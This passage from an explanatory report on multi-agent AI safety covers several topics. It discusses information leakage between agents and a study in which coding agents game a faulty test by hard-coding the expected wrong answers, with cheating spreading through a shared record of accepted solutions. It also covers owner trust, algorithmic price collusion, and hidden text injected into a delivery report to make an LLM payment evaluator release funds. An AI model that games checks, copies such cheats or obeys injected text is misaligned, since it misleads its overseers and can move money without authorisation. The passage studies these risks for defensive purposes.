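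Messages between agents can also leak secrets. Eisenach and colleagues give the example of one agent that reads private files but has no network access, and another that searches the web but cannot read the files. If the first agent may send only messages of exactly k bytes, each message can reveal at most 8k bits about the files, however much the second agent sends out afterwards, so a 100-byte question could leak up to 800 bits. This limit assumes that the agents cannot communicate in any other way, such as through the timing or number of messages. L3M does not yet enforce a limit on the total leaked across messages.

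### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents can also influence one another without breaking any access rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. They were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code to fit particular test inputs, and to report a task that could not be completed. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

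Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' solutions, which software had marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

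Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) cheated anyway. The record they saw still contained working code that passed the test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison may overstate the neighbours' influence, because a problem that is easy to cheat on would make both an agent and its neighbours more likely to cheat. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

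About four-fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and the effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The tasks were also unusual because an honest agent could not pass them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread between agents through a shared message board, though the strength of the effect is unclear.

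Vaid did not test access or data-flow rules, but the experiments suggest why such rules could miss this behaviour. The agents had only five tools, which let them list, read and write files, run the visible tests and submit their work. A cheating agent could read the shared record, write its code and submit it without using any other tool or contacting a forbidden server. A rule protecting the test file would not catch code that returns the expected wrong answer, because that code leaves the file untouched. The violation lies in what the code means, as it did in the runs that Tether excluded because no label or flow rule applied.

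Something similar could happen in the invoice office if software accepts an invoice whenever the entered amount matches the purchase order. An agent with a mismatched invoice could type in the amount from the purchase order. Other agents would see "accepted" in the shared log and do the same. Every payment would still be made only once, after approval, to a registered supplier.

Context isolation might help, because agents that see no cheating have less to copy. In large teams, almost no agents cheated when the record was empty. But sharing work is often the reason for having a team. Vaid leaves open whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread, and suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Warnings should also come early. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

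These results also mean that engineers can't assume a rate measured on an agent working alone, such as cheating 7% of the time, will hold when it works in a team. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system together, starting with a few agents in a sandbox and gradually making the conditions more realistic. Testers should also inject faults, such as a missing agent or a corrupted message, and check whether the system keeps the effects from spreading.

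### When a neighbour has another owner

Now suppose Ash has its own agent, which sends invoices directly to the office's planning agent. The office may have a proof that it pays only Ash's real account *if* Ash's agent reports only account changes that Ash has authorised. The proof is still correct, but the office cannot check that condition, because it cannot inspect the agent's harness, policy or logs, and Ash can replace the model at any time. Even a correctly signed message could come from an agent that someone has fooled.

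The safest response is to drop the assumption and find out what the office can guarantee whatever Ash's agent sends:

| Guarantee | The office owns every agent | Ash runs its own agent |
|---|---|---|
| Money goes only to registered accounts, once per approved invoice | Holds if the office's monitor and register work | Still holds, because the office controls both |
| Only permitted people read the office's data | Labels can enforce this | Only until the office sends Ash the data |
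| Every question gets an answer | The office can test and repair its agents | Depends on Ash, though the office can set a time limit |
| The office can cancel a mistaken order | Yes, if its software allows it | Depends on Ash's cooperation or a contract |

Guarantees about the office's own actions carry over best to a network, because the others depend on what happens inside Ash's systems or on undoing something that has already crossed the boundary. Reid and colleagues point out that agents can make commitments far faster than people or legal processes can obtain a remedy from another organisation.

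Even an honest neighbouring agent can cause a misunderstanding if it uses a word differently from the agent receiving its message. Ash's agent might mark an invoice "authorised" because Ash's sales manager has signed it off. The planning agent might take this to mean that the office's bookkeeper has approved the payment. Both agents would be following their own rules, and a check of the message format would find nothing wrong.

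A company can also end up in this position without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers becomes part of a multi-owner system as soon as one of them sends an agent.

Their report proposes controls that depend on cooperation between the owners. Some belong in an agreement, and others in the infrastructure that the agents share:

| Problem | What owners can agree | What shared infrastructure can do |
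|---|---|---|
| Words with different meanings | Definitions of terms such as "delivery" | Enforce a common message format |
| Malicious text spreading between companies | Joint attack tests | Restrict agents to monitored channels, and tag data with its origin at every handoff |
| False claims in negotiations | Standards of conduct, arbitrators and cancellation periods | Keep reputation records, and let agents prove a claim without revealing the data behind it |
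| Agents exhausting a shared resource | Usage limits | Set quotas, and slow or pause agents automatically |

Some of these controls depend on further assumptions. A tag showing where data came from is useful only if every company's harness preserves it. A reputation record has little effect if a dishonest agent can return under a new identity. Reid and colleagues present the controls as options, with little evidence yet of how well they work between companies. In conversations with industry in mid-2026, they found that organisations rarely built systems of coordinating agents on purpose.

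Some harmful behaviour between agents with different owners would leave no trace in their messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by about 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not language models and had no explicit way to communicate, but they could learn from one another's prices that competing hard did not pay. Each seller's access rules would allow its algorithm to set its prices, so only someone watching the whole market could notice the pattern.

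Payments between strangers raise the problem of trust most directly. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the security of agents that trade and pay on their owners' behalf. It treats trust between agents as one of five areas of risk, alongside agent integrity, payment authorisation, market manipulation and legal compliance. It also identifies 12 ways a failure in one layer of the system can cause harm in another, such as injected text leading to an unauthorised transfer.

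The Agent Commerce Protocol, one of the reviewed systems, has four phases. The agents negotiate and sign their terms, then place the payment and the work in escrow, where neither side can take them. An evaluator agent judges whether the work meets the terms, and the protocol then releases or returns the payment. Software can enforce most of this, and engineers could check the few permitted steps much as they would a fixed workflow.

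Under this protocol, the office has to assume that the escrow software works and that the evaluator judges correctly, but no longer that Ash will deliver after being paid. Mao and colleagues warn that the evaluator is a new target for attackers. If it is a language model that reads the supplier's delivery report, hidden text in the report might cause it to release the money.

Even this protection was often missing in early 2026. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited estimate that agents on the protocol's main platform had paid each other over $3 million without escrow or verification. Several of the payment standards they reviewed were still drafts or research proposals. They judged the Machine Payments Protocol, written by Stripe and the payments network Tempo, to be the most mature because it was already in live use.
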